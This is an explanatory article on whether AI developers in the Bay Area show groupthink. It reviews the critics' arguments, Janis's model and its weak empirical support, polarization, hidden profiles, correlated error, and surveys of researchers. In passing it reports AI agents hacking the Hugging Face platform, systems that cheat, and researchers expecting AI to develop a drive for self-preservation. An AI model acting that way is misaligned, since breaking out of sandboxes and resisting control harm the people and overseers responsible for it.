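# Groupthink among AI developers, and how concentrated views in the Bay Area affect safety decisions

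## What is the charge of groupthink, and who makes it?

Groupthink among AI developers is the alleged tendency of the people who build the most capable AI systems to share assumptions and leave them unexamined. The psychologist Irving Janis popularised the word in the early 1970s to describe a process in which a group's wish for agreement displaces critical examination of its options. Critics who apply it to AI are referring to a few companies, most of them in or near San Francisco, whose decisions affect many people elsewhere. They disagree about what the shared mistake is. Some think developers expect too much of their technology, some think developers are too afraid of it, and others think the fear is reasonable and developers should act on it.

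### The companies and their vocabulary

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. The usual examples are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI have offices near each other in San Francisco. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) recounts how a community organizer, Dony Christie, chose a park between them for a picnic about slowing AI down. Meta has its headquarters in the Bay Area too, in Menlo Park, and Elon Musk's xAI began in the region. Google DeepMind is a partial exception because it has its headquarters in London, though its parent company, Google, has its own in Mountain View.

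Executives and researchers at these companies choose what kind of system to train, which dangerous abilities to test it for, and when and in what form to release it. Governments set some limits, but the companies decide much of this themselves, and sometimes very few people make the decision. At Meta, for example, leaders argued every week over whether to publish Llama 2's weights, the parameters that let anyone run or change the model. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist, and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, pressed for release until the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, agreed. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, which reports LeCun's account, adds that a whole startup industry followed.

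Most of these companies say they are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, but the term has no agreed exact definition. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The science writer Philip Ball notes in Prospect that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has instead talked of replacing a "median" human. Ball objects that such definitions pick out whatever abilities happen to be achievable and commercially useful. This matters for any claim about consensus, because two people who both say that AGI is three years away may be predicting different things. Superintelligence, meaning a system well beyond human ability, is even less clearly defined.

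Existential risk is the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control over its future. A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI causes such a catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade above 10%. Such an estimate is a degree of belief, since there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency.

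Two movements took up this worry early and supplied many of the researchers who now work on AI safety. Effective altruists try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Members of the rationalist community, which grew up largely around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, try to reason more accurately and correct their own biases. The two movements overlap, and both are strong in the Bay Area. Many of their members also accept longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. Few outsiders had heard of these movements or ideas until recently. By September 2026, an X account linked to the US Department of War had declared that the country would "NEVER be an effective altruist country". *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026) opens its critique of these movements with that post.

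### The San Francisco consensus

The best-known description of what developers are supposed to agree on comes from an insider. Eric Schmidt, who led Google from 2001 to 2011, had put the label "San Francisco Consensus" on it by April 2025, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself*. Schmidt, in *The San Francisco Consensus*, an essay for Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025), grants that AI experts quarrel over existential risk, open and closed models, regulation and national security. Beneath the quarrels, Schmidt thinks, most of the people leading AI development accept three premises:

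1. Scaling works: ever-larger models will keep driving rapid progress.
2. Time is short: many of these people expect superintelligence within two to five years.
3. Transformative AI, meaning systems that can outdo humans at many tasks, will bring humanity unprecedented benefits.

The premise about scaling rests on the observation that a model's prediction errors fall along a fairly smooth curve as developers add data, computing power and parameters. Schmidt said at Harvard that more data, electricity and chips produce one new ability after another. That claim goes further than the curve supports, because nobody can tell from a steady fall in prediction error which abilities will appear or when. The short timeline usually also relies on recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI systems will become able to improve themselves and that each improvement will help produce the next.

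Public statements by company heads in 2025 fit the description well. Wladawsky-Berger (2026), reviewing the volume, repeats three statements that its editors collected. Altman was confident that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected human-level systems in three to five years, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected "powerful AI" in two to three years.

Schmidt's claim of a consensus rests on personal impression. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he explains the name by saying that everyone in San Francisco believes this, "everyone I know, anyway". His own timeline is longer than the one he attributes to the consensus. According to RAISE Summit's *AI and the Genesis of a New Epoch*, he guessed that AI would transform the world in about six years, compared with about three for the builders. In the essay, Schmidt also warns against taking consensus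 for truth. He compares the San Francisco view to postwar Keynesianism and the later Washington consensus on free markets, both of which mixed observable fact with ideological commitment, and recalls that many in Silicon Valley were too optimistic about the internet in the 2000s. He adds that some leading thinkers reject the consensus, many Europeans are more sceptical, and China has concentrated more on practical applications.

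None of Schmidt's three premises is about how dangerous AI is. A researcher with a p(doom) of 1% and one with a p(doom) of 50% could both accept scaling and short timelines, and could even agree about what the benefits would be if humanity survives. So evidence that developers hold these premises would not show that they think alike about safety.

### What the critics allege

LeCun's complaint is about the technology. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, and left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI Labs. In a New York Times interview, republished as DT Next's *An AI pioneer warns the tech ‘herd’ is marching*, LeCun described a "herd effect" in which everyone in Silicon Valley has to work on large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which learn from enormous quantities of text. LeCun calls believers in scaling "LLM-pilled", and argues that LLMs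 will never reach human-level intelligence because they cannot plan ahead, have no grasp of the physical world, and make mistakes that pile up as tasks grow more complex.

According to French Tech Journal's paraphrase of his talk at VivaTech, a Paris technology fair, LeCun thinks so many clever people make the same mistake because every company poaches the same engineers and chases the same benchmarks, so none can risk deviating. Benchmarks are the standard tests on which developers compare models. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) supports the part about hiring. It calls frontier AI "a single, tightly connected ecosystem" whose members recruit from one small pool, and reports that Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic within a month. But LeCun's mechanism differs from the one Janis had in mind, because rivals can converge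 without wanting agreement or silencing doubters if each thinks it too risky to be the odd one out.

LeCun is not a neutral witness, because he lost an argument about research direction at Meta and then founded a company on the idea he had argued for. Olson (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg Picks Groupthink Over AI Godfather*, took LeCun's side and read his departure as a sign that Meta preferred copying OpenAI to looking for the next advance. Two others quoted in the Times interview were less persuaded. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, agreed that LLMs are not a path to true intelligence but pointed out that LeCun's alternative is unproven. Rayan Krishnan, whose company Vals AI tracks model performance, said that progress was not slowing down. Whether LeCun is right about LLMs is a separate question from whether AI developers are behaving as a herd, since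 they could be copying one another and still be right.

LeCun also thinks that developers are too frightened. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that effective altruists inside the companies suffer from "paranoia" that leads them to make poor decisions. When OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, LeCun saw evidence of badly designed sandboxes, the sealed environments in which developers test software, but not of dangerous machines. He called Amodei "deluded" and pointed out that Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to effective altruism. Forlini reports that Amodei denies being an effective altruist and that Anthropic says its employees hold a diverse range of views.

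Josh Marshall, the founder of the political news site Talking Points Memo, came to a similar suspicion, though he is much further from the field. He watched current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic trade extinction probabilities online and asked where the numbers came from. They looked to him like the product of a "niche community" that knows little about the fields in which the catastrophe would have to happen and has borrowed a taste for unbounded speculation from venture capital. In Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare*, he added that rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists are ubiquitous both among those who develop AI and among those who sound the alarm about it.

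Marshall also uses the phrase "hive mind", which is an odd description of people whose estimates, mocked by Marshall, run from under 10% to over 50%. They may share the habit of putting the question as a probability of extinction by a certain date, and that habit could mislead them all despite their different answers. Marshall is also more careful than the mockery suggests, admitting to a lack of technical background and granting that developers are building fast systems that cheat and do things nobody intended. Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’* states outright that even if these movements' ideas are absurd, that would not make AI safe.

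Ball criticises the industry as a whole more than any subculture within it. He argues that technology companies have set the terms of public debate by exploiting old stories about rebellious machines and a myth of super-smart men, and that they now seem to believe the myth themselves. Ball quotes the linguist Emily Bender, of the University of Washington, who complains that journalists believe insiders too readily and confine critics to a "sceptics box". Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, worries in the same article that rules designed around "a future fantasy" would neglect the technology already in use. These criticisms concern how developers' shared views affect everyone else's thinking, and they could all be correct whether or not those views distort decisions inside the companies.

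A more hostile version of the charge focuses on the rationalists' history. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, accuses the community of fostering salvation stories and abusive experiments, and asks why the public should now trust its alumni on AI. Such allegations, where true, may be a reason to want outside checks on these people, but they give little reason to think an argument about AI is wrong.

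In a 2024 paper in First Monday, computer scientist Timnit Gebru and philosopher Émile P. Torres ask why anyone wants to build AGI in the first place. They attribute the goal to a bundle of seven ideologies they abbreviate as TESCREAL. Transhumanists want to use technology to take humans beyond their biological limits, and extropians add a faith in endless progress. Singularitarians expect machine superintelligence to radically change the course of history, and cosmists look forward to spreading intelligence through space. The other three are rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace the bundle's values to Anglo-American eugenics and argue that eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. They argue that this leads to systems that harm marginalized groups and centralize power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity"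 helps the builders evade accountability.

Gebru and Torres trace these ideologies to eugenics, but a belief's origins cannot settle whether it is true. Even Globaia, in a sympathetic summary, concedes that many people working on AI are unaware of their proximity to these ideologies. If so, the influence would have to come through founders, funders and the goals they set, and that claim needs its own evidence. Gebru and Torres also recommend that researchers build systems for defined tasks, which one can accept without any view about eugenics. Their reason is that developers can write safety protocols for a defined task but not for a machine that is supposed to do everything.

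The remaining critics think developers have good reason to be afraid and do too little about it. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Gary Marcus, a long-standing sceptic about current AI, thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI will do soon, but Talking Points Memo quotes him calling the "thought processes" in the two companies "self-indulgent and dangerous". At the picnic that Marketplace visited, the protest organizer Elliot Callender wanted a complete stop to advanced AI development. Matthew Khoriaty, who had just turned down a job at Amazon for a safety fellowship, preferred heavy regulation and legal liability. Skye Gunasekaran, who researches AI agents at a software company, called safety an engineering problem, and Callender disagreed.

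### Can all of them be right?

The critics accuse the same people of too much confidence, too much fear, and too little action on that fear. The first two complaints are compatible, because someone who overestimates what LLMs will become may expect both a cure for every disease and the end of the world. Ball makes roughly this point in observing that "boosters" and "doomers" both proclaim the technology's awesome power. LeCun can therefore consistently make both complaints.

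The charge of inaction is harder to fit in. Suppose a developer delays a model for two months to test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Callender would consider that far too little. LeCun might well consider it paranoid, Stilgoe a distraction from harms already under way, and Gebru and Torres a symptom of having built an all-purpose system at all. These critics want different things from the company, and some of their demands conflict. One form of the inaction charge holds even if the fear is baseless, which is that people who sincerely put the chance of extinction above 10% are acting wrongly by their own standards when they carry on. But this shows only that they are inconsistent, or perhaps that they have a bad argument for why their participation helps, not that they are wrong about AI.

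It would therefore be a mistake to count heads and conclude that, with so many critics, there must be a groupthink problem. They are not witnesses to the same offence. To get anywhere, one has to split the accusation into claims that evidence could settle separately:

1. Developers agree, on some specified question, more than equally informed people elsewhere do.
2. They agree for bad reasons, such as social pressure, selective hiring or financial interest, and not because the evidence persuaded them.
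3. Their agreement changes safety decisions, so that they test, release or pace their work differently from how they would if they disagreed.

Schmidt claims only that developers agree. LeCun accuses them of following the herd, which would be a bad reason to agree. But he is explaining their choice of research direction, which may or may not affect safety. Marshall discusses the reasons for agreement at length but says little about any particular release.

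Proving one of these claims does not prove the next. People close to a technology may agree because they saw the evidence first, and people who agree for bad reasons may still be right. A company whose staff all share the same fear may release a model early because a competitor is about to release one, in which case changing the staff's minds would not change the release date.

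## When does agreement in a group lead to error?

Calling the agreement among AI developers groupthink, in Irving Janis's sense, means claiming that a particular process took place in a particular group. Janis described the process in enough detail for other psychologists to test it, and his theory has done rather poorly in those tests. Two less famous effects have held up better, and both can occur in groups where nobody is afraid to speak. Like-minded people tend to become more extreme when they talk to one another, and groups neglect information that only one member has.

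### Janis's model

Janis started with American decisions that had ended badly, including the failure to prepare for an attack on Pearl Harbor, the Bay of Pigs invasion and the escalation in Vietnam. He compared them with two decisions he thought leaders had made well, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. He concluded that in the bad cases a close-knit group had put unanimity first.

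Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, set out the full model before criticising it. It begins with conditions. The group must be at least moderately cohesive, which Janis held to be necessary but not sufficient. Groupthink becomes likelier if outsiders have little contact with the group, if the leader pushes a favourite option, if there is no methodical procedure for weighing options, and if the members share a background and an ideology. Stress adds to the danger. It may come from an outside threat, when members have little hope of finding a better answer than the leader's, or from a temporary loss of confidence after failures, a very hard task or a moral dilemma. Under these conditions members start to seek agreement for its own sake, and eight symptoms appear:

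1. an illusion that the group is invulnerable
2. a belief that the group is inherently moral
3. collective rationalisation, by which members explain away warnings
4. stereotyped views of opponents
5. pressure on dissenters
6. self-censorship
7. an illusion of unanimity
8. "mindguards", members who take it on themselves to keep unwelcome information out

The group's decision-making then has seven faults. Members consider too few options and too few objectives. They do not re-examine the option they prefer or the ones they have rejected. They search poorly for information, attend selectively to what they find, and make no backup plans.

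Janis wrote in 1989 that a few of these symptoms are not enough to diagnose groupthink, and that practically all of them must be present, together with the conditions and the faults. Critics of AI companies describe several of the symptoms. People at a company founded to make AI safe might well believe in its morality, and a race with rivals looks like an outside threat. Those symptoms alone would not meet Janis's standard. He also had in mind a small group making a decision under severe stress. The leaders of an AI company in the week before a release might fit that description, but several thousand people who live in the Bay Area and read the same blogs do not, though their thinking may be flawed in other ways.

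### How the model has fared

*Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) describes the most ambitious historical test of groupthink, which Philip Tetlock and colleagues carried out in 1992. They used historians' accounts to profile how the group behaved in each of ten cases, then compared each profile with an ideal profile of groupthink and with ideal profiles of careful decision-making. The results matched Janis's verdict on all seven cases he had analysed, and also classed the British cabinet's appeasement of Nazi Germany as groupthink. Two military rescues that Janis had suspected of groupthink, of the ship *Mayaguez* and of the American hostages in Iran, did not fit the pattern. The Iran mission still failed, so a group can decide with some care and have the decision end in disaster.

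Tetlock and colleagues also tested which conditions led groups to seek agreement. Structural and procedural faults had a strong effect, but cohesion and stress had little. This is a problem for Janis's theory, which treats cohesion as the one necessary condition. Even the results that support the theory should be given less weight, because the historians knew how each decision had turned out, and Aldag and Fuller cite evidence that people who know of a bad outcome infer a bad process behind it.

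Laboratory experiments gave Janis's theory less support. In 1977, Matie Flowers had teams of students play school administrators deciding what to do about an ageing teacher who could not keep order. Some teams were made up of friends and others of strangers, and Flowers trained some leaders to press their own view. Teams with these leaders proposed fewer solutions and used fewer facts, but it made no difference whether the members were friends. Carrie Leana's 1985 experiment found more self-censorship in the groups that were not cohesive, perhaps because it is easier to contradict a friend than a stranger. Of all Janis's conditions, a domineering leader has the most consistent support, though Aldag and Fuller point out that a leader who shuts down discussion will produce a narrow discussion almost by definition.

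Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies of the theory in 25 years, and found that few experiments had produced the bad decisions groupthink is supposed to cause. In 2000, Won-Woo Park tested 23 predictions of Janis's groupthink model. According to Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, the results matched two of the predictions and went significantly in the opposite direction for seven.

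There is some evidence for the last step of Janis's model, from a bad decision process to a bad result. In 1987 he and two co-authors scored 19 international crises and found that the more faults there were in how American leaders made decisions, the worse the outcomes were for American interests. Esser thought it was too early to judge the whole model, partly because researchers had not agreed on how to measure cohesion or the symptoms. Students given an invented personnel problem are also, arguably, a poor substitute for a war cabinet. These are fair reasons to keep studying the theory, but they don't justify using it to diagnose people one has never met.

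Robert Baron argued in 2005 that groupthink is far more widespread than psychologists first thought, according to Rose's *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (2011). If Baron is right, critics will easily find symptoms of groupthink inside AI companies, but those symptoms will be weak evidence of bad decisions, because plenty of organisations that decide well enough have them too.

Most people who use the word "groupthink" probably mean only that a group values agreement too much. Aldag does not object to that, but notes that psychologists knew of the danger long before Janis. In the 1930s, Richard Schanck described "pluralistic ignorance", in which each member who doubts the plan believes that nobody else does, and so keeps quiet. A critic can accuse a company of this without accepting anything else in Janis's model.

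### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven of its crew died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where rubber O-rings failed to seal in the cold. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch in such cold weather. NASA managers disputed the engineers' reasoning. Thiokol's managers then discussed it among themselves and withdrew the advice.

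Many textbooks present the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger as groupthink. Esser and Joanne Lindoerfer found 88 statements about elements of Janis's model in the presidential commission's report on the accident. Statements that an element was present outnumbered those that it was absent by two to one, and the ratio rose during the last 24 hours before launch.

Aldag and Fuller were not persuaded by Esser and Lindoerfer's analysis. Esser and Lindoerfer admitted that they had no comparison group, so nobody knows what ratio the same method would give for a sound decision. They found no statements about whether the group was cohesive. And agreement would grow as a deadline approaches in any group that reaches a decision. Two later case studies, both of which relied mainly on the commission's report, disagreed about which symptoms of groupthink were present. Gregory Moorhead and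 colleagues found all eight, while Esser found five and saw no illusion of invulnerability, belief in the group's morality or stereotyping.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a rival explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Over years of earlier flights, engineers had found damage to the O-rings. Each time, they analysed the damage, concluded that it was within a safe margin, and flew again, and each safe return made the next case look more ordinary. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. On this account, nobody at the teleconference had to crave harmony or suppress doubts. The engineers did speak up, but they wanted NASA to treat as intolerable a risk that everyone had accepted many times while following the proper procedures, and they lacked the numbers that NASA's engineering culture required.

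The open dissent that evening fits Vaughan's explanation better than it fits self-censorship or an illusion of unanimity, though the pressure on the engineers is consistent with Janis's account. If groupthink was to blame, a more impartial chairman might have saved the crew, but if Vaughan is right, a freer discussion on the last evening would have come years too late, because the participants would still have had the same idea of acceptable risk. Scholars disagree about what kind of failure Challenger was even though investigators had sworn testimony, and someone trying to diagnose an AI company from the outside usually doesn't even have minutes of its meetings.

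### Talk among like-minded people

Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, brought together 63 Colorado citizens in small groups to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Some groups came from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and others from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. After the discussions, the liberals were more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives were more conservative. Psychologists call this group polarization, meaning that a group moves further in the direction it already leaned.

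*When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010), a later article on the experiment, reported that opinions within each group also became more alike, and that both changes appeared even when participants gave their opinions anonymously. People who merely give in to a group have little reason to keep up the pretence anonymously, so many of these participants had presumably changed their minds.

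The psychologist Clark McCauley made the same distinction when he re-examined Janis's historical cases. He separated compliance, where people agree in public but not in private, from internalization, where they come to believe what the group believes. He found compliance in only two of the six groupthink decisions he studied, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam. If a confidential survey showed that staff at an AI company believe what they say in public, that would be evidence against compliance but would not change the likelihood of polarization.

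Psychologists usually give two explanations for polarization. One is that people like to appear at least as committed as those around them. The other is that in a group that leans one way, most of the arguments members can think of lean that way too, so they hear new reasons for what they already believed and few reasons against it. Members may respond sensibly to each argument and still go wrong by treating the arguments they happened to hear as a fair sample of all the arguments there are. Groups in Boulder and Colorado Springs discussed the same issues and their views moved apart, so where an issue has a true answer, they cannot both have been getting closer to it.

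Discussion does not always polarize a group. Sunstein (2000) treats polarization as a statistical regularity, but notes that it does not appear systematically in the groups organised by the political scientist James Fishkin, who gives ordinary citizens briefing materials with competing claims on each issue. AI researchers, unlike the Coloradans, can also often settle a dispute by running an experiment. If they polarize, they probably do so most on questions where experiments help least, such as the probability of human extinction.

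### What only one person knows

In an example from Stasser and Titus (1985), three people must choose between options A and B. Seven facts favour A, four favour B, and all eleven are equally convincing, so anyone who knew them all would choose A. But while all three people know B's four facts, A's are divided so that two people know two each and the third knows three. Each person therefore knows more reasons for B than for A, and all three would vote for B, the worse option. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile.

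Discussion should lead the group to A, because each member knows something the others don't. It often fails, partly because facts known to more members are more likely to come up. If each of three members has an independent 50% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all three know comes up with probability 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%, while a fact that only one knows comes up half the time.

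Stasser and Titus asked groups of four students to pick the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, 83% of the groups chose the strongest candidate. Fewer than a quarter did when the researchers divided that candidate's good points among the members, a setup called a hidden profile. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 such studies in 2012 and found that groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information.

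The effect appears in professionals as well as students. Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1998), in *Diagnosing groups*, gave teams of three physicians two invented cases to diagnose, and the physicians brought up facts they all had sooner and more often than facts only one of them had. Abele, Stasser and Vaughan-Parsons, in *Information Sharing and Cognitive Centrality*, let senior business executives search for their own information about job candidates, and their groups also mentioned shared facts more than unique ones. Longer meetings do not seem to help. In a meta-analysis of 72 studies, as summarised by the University of Missouri–St. Louis, groups that talked more tended to share less of what only a few members knew.

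Groups can decide badly when they neglect information that only some members have, even if everyone means well. In an experiment in *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. They spent more of the discussion on facts that everyone had, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected how well they decided. Groups can neglect unshared information even without a wish for harmony. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* (Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, 2008) lists other causes, including that people have too much to remember and that they recall best whatever supports their first preference.

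A group may be more likely to overlook evidence when it believes its question has no definite answer. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* (Stasser and Stewart, 1992), students read a murder mystery and discussed who did it. Some groups believed they had enough evidence to solve the case, while others believed they would have to make a judgment on incomplete evidence. The groups that thought they could solve it were better at bringing out the clues scattered among their members. Executives deciding whether a model is safe enough to release may feel that they can only make a judgment, unlike engineers looking for a bug, who know there is an answer to find. That would make one tester's odd result easier for the executives to overlook.

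### What sixteen opinions are worth

People who read the same sources and talk mostly to one another may make the same mistakes. This tendency to be wrong in the same direction is called correlated error.

Suppose *n* people each estimate some quantity. Each estimate equals the truth plus an error, the errors average zero over many questions, and every person's error has the same variance, σ². The errors of any two people have correlation *r*, which is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same mistake. When we add up the *n* errors, the variance of the total contains *n* terms of σ², one for each person, and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of *r*σ², one for each ordered pair of people. To get the variance of the average, we divide by *n*²:

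variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

If the errors were independent, an average of *m* estimates would have variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent estimates that the group is worth:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

A group of 16 people is equivalent to 16/4, or 4, independent opinions when *r* = 0.2, and to 16/8.5, or about 1.9, when *r* = 0.5. Adding more people of the same kind hardly helps, because the number of independent opinions, *m*, can never exceed 1/*r*. When *r* = 0.5, increasing the group from 16 to 100 people raises *m* only from about 1.9 to slightly less than 2.

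The spread of opinions also doesn't show the shared part of the error, because that part shifts every opinion equally. The extinction estimates that Marshall mocked differ widely, but all of them could be too high, or all too low. Discussion like the one in Colorado can add to the problem by bringing opinions closer together, which makes members more confident even though their agreement is now weaker evidence.

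A group with correlated errors can still be more accurate than an independent group if its members know more. If 16 experts have individual errors of typically about 1 unit, with *r* = 0.5, their average will typically be off by about 0.7. The average of 16 independent amateurs whose errors are typically about 4 units will typically be off by about 1. Agreement alone isn't enough to estimate *r*, since people also agree when they are all correct. Measuring *r* requires questions whose answers are known, and the largest questions about AI do not have answers yet.

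### Does variety beat ability?

One remedy for shared mistakes might be to choose people who think differently, even if they are somewhat less skilled. The economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page published the best-known argument for this in 2004. In their model, problem solvers search for high values on a ring of 2,000 random numbers. Each solver checks the numbers at fixed distances ahead, such as 3, 7 and 11 places, moves whenever it finds a higher one, and stops when none of them is higher. Hong and Page compared teams of the best individual solvers with teams drawn at random. Team members took turns, each starting where the last had stopped, and the random teams reached higher numbers on average. The best solvers had similar rules, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

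Hong and Page also proved that, under certain conditions, a large enough random team will almost surely beat an equally large team of the best individuals. The mathematician Abigail Thompson replied in 2014 that the theorem has almost no content. It assumes that no solver always finds the best solution, and that wherever one solver gets stuck, some other solver can improve. A big enough random team will contain every kind of solver, so it cannot get stuck. The team of the best individuals consists, in the limit, of copies of a single solver, which the theorem assumes will sometimes get stuck. Thompson argues that the simulation shows only that randomness can help a search, which computer scientists already knew and which has little to do with human diversity.

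Thompson seems right about the theorem. It still implies that a copy of someone already on the team adds nothing, but that also follows from the formula for correlated error when *r* = 1. It does not imply that people with different backgrounds make different mistakes about AI, or that the difference would make up for knowing less. Experience is also nearly useless on a ring of random numbers, because nothing learned in one place applies in the next, whereas it does help in engineering a language model. Predicting what a technology will do to the world before anyone has built it may be somewhat closer to the random ring.

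### Signs that would tell the two apart

No single observation separates groupthink from agreement that people reached on the evidence, but several would shift the odds:

- Staff answer differently on an anonymous form than they do under their own names. That points to pressure, although matching answers do not clear the group.
- New recruits arrive with varied opinions and converge within months, although no new evidence has come out in the meantime.
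- Members say in advance which result would change their minds, and then do change them when it arrives. This is a good sign, and explaining away one failed prediction after another is a bad one.
- Someone with unwelcome information can get it to the people who decide, and records show that they discussed it.
- Outsiders who have seen the same data, but do not work or socialise with the group, come to the same conclusion.
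- When forecasts fall due, the misses lie on both sides of the outcome. If nearly everyone misses on the same side time after time, they shared an error, though it may have come from reading the same things and not from any pressure to agree.

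## How alike are the beliefs of people at the leading AI companies?

As of 2026, nobody appears to have published a survey of a random sample of staff at the frontier AI developers. Researchers could promise anonymity and ask staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI when they expect AGI, how likely they think a catastrophe is, and what their employer should do about it. The survey would be easy to design, but only the companies have the staff lists needed to draw a random sample. To judge whether developers agree, outsiders have to rely on a few interviews, some surveys of AI researchers who mostly work elsewhere, an open letter, and political data about the technology industry as a whole.

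### What insiders told interviewers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) comes closest to a study of people at the leading AI companies. In August and September 2025, the researchers interviewed 25 AI researchers, including seven at frontier developers and four who had left one. They asked whether AI would automate AI research, and whether recursive self-improvement might then speed up into an "intelligence explosion".

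All seven insiders had thought about this and said it came up regularly at work, with encouragement from their superiors. One added that the discussions go on even among people who don't believe in AGI. Academics were less used to the question. One PhD student doubted that most AI researchers ever think about it, and another said that anyone who raises it in a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Most insiders also saw a clear path from current models to AI that does AI research, through many small improvements. Academics more often thought this would first require a conceptual breakthrough.

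The insiders disagreed about how AI self-improvement would unfold. One liked the word "singularity" because they could not picture what would come after a system started improving itself that quickly. Another expected gradual change and thought people were wrong to imagine somebody suddenly getting it working one day. The 25 participants were split over "red lines", meaning capability thresholds that would trigger a strong response from governments or developers. One insider said that verifying compliance would be "a nightmare", and another expected any threshold chosen now to look "pretty silly" in hindsight. Almost everyone favoured some form of transparency.

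Seven people is a very small sample, and they were probably unusual. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, of whom 25 took part. They found ten of the 25 through recommendations and personal contacts, some made at a training programme for AI safety researchers, and the other 15 through papers and workshops on related subjects. Someone who finds talk of an intelligence explosion silly would have had little reason to accept the invitation. So although 20 of the 25 ranked automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, we can infer little from this about what a typical employee thinks. Participants generally said that their colleagues thought much as they did, but this is weak evidence because people tend to overestimate how many others share their opinions.

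### Surveys of the wider field

Field had already surveyed a larger group in writing for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About 10% replied, and the final sample was 111.

Their answers tended to fall into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool thought that future systems would have no goals of their own, that humans could always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overblown. They also wanted AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation, and thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The clusters are fairly loose. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at 0.25 one belief accounts for only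 about 6% of the variation in the other.

Field also compared professions. The numbers below are average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
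| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers differ from the other groups on most of these statements, but only seven of them seem to have answered. Field gives each group's size as a percentage, and the percentages fit a total of 86 people, with eight in safety and 14 in industry, better than they fit 111. Every average in the safety column is a whole number of sevenths (1.86 is 13/7 and 4.71 is 33/7), so one of the eight apparently skipped these statements. Most of the safety researchers had also taken part in the same fellowship in Cambridge,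 England, and had probably read many of the same things there.

The industry column doesn't represent frontier developers well, because it covers anyone who does machine learning for a company. On average, these people doubted that existing methods could produce AGI, which is hard to reconcile with Eric Schmidt's premise that scaling works. They also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. If the insiders that Field and colleagues later interviewed are at all typical, frontier staff differ from much of their own industry as well as from academia.

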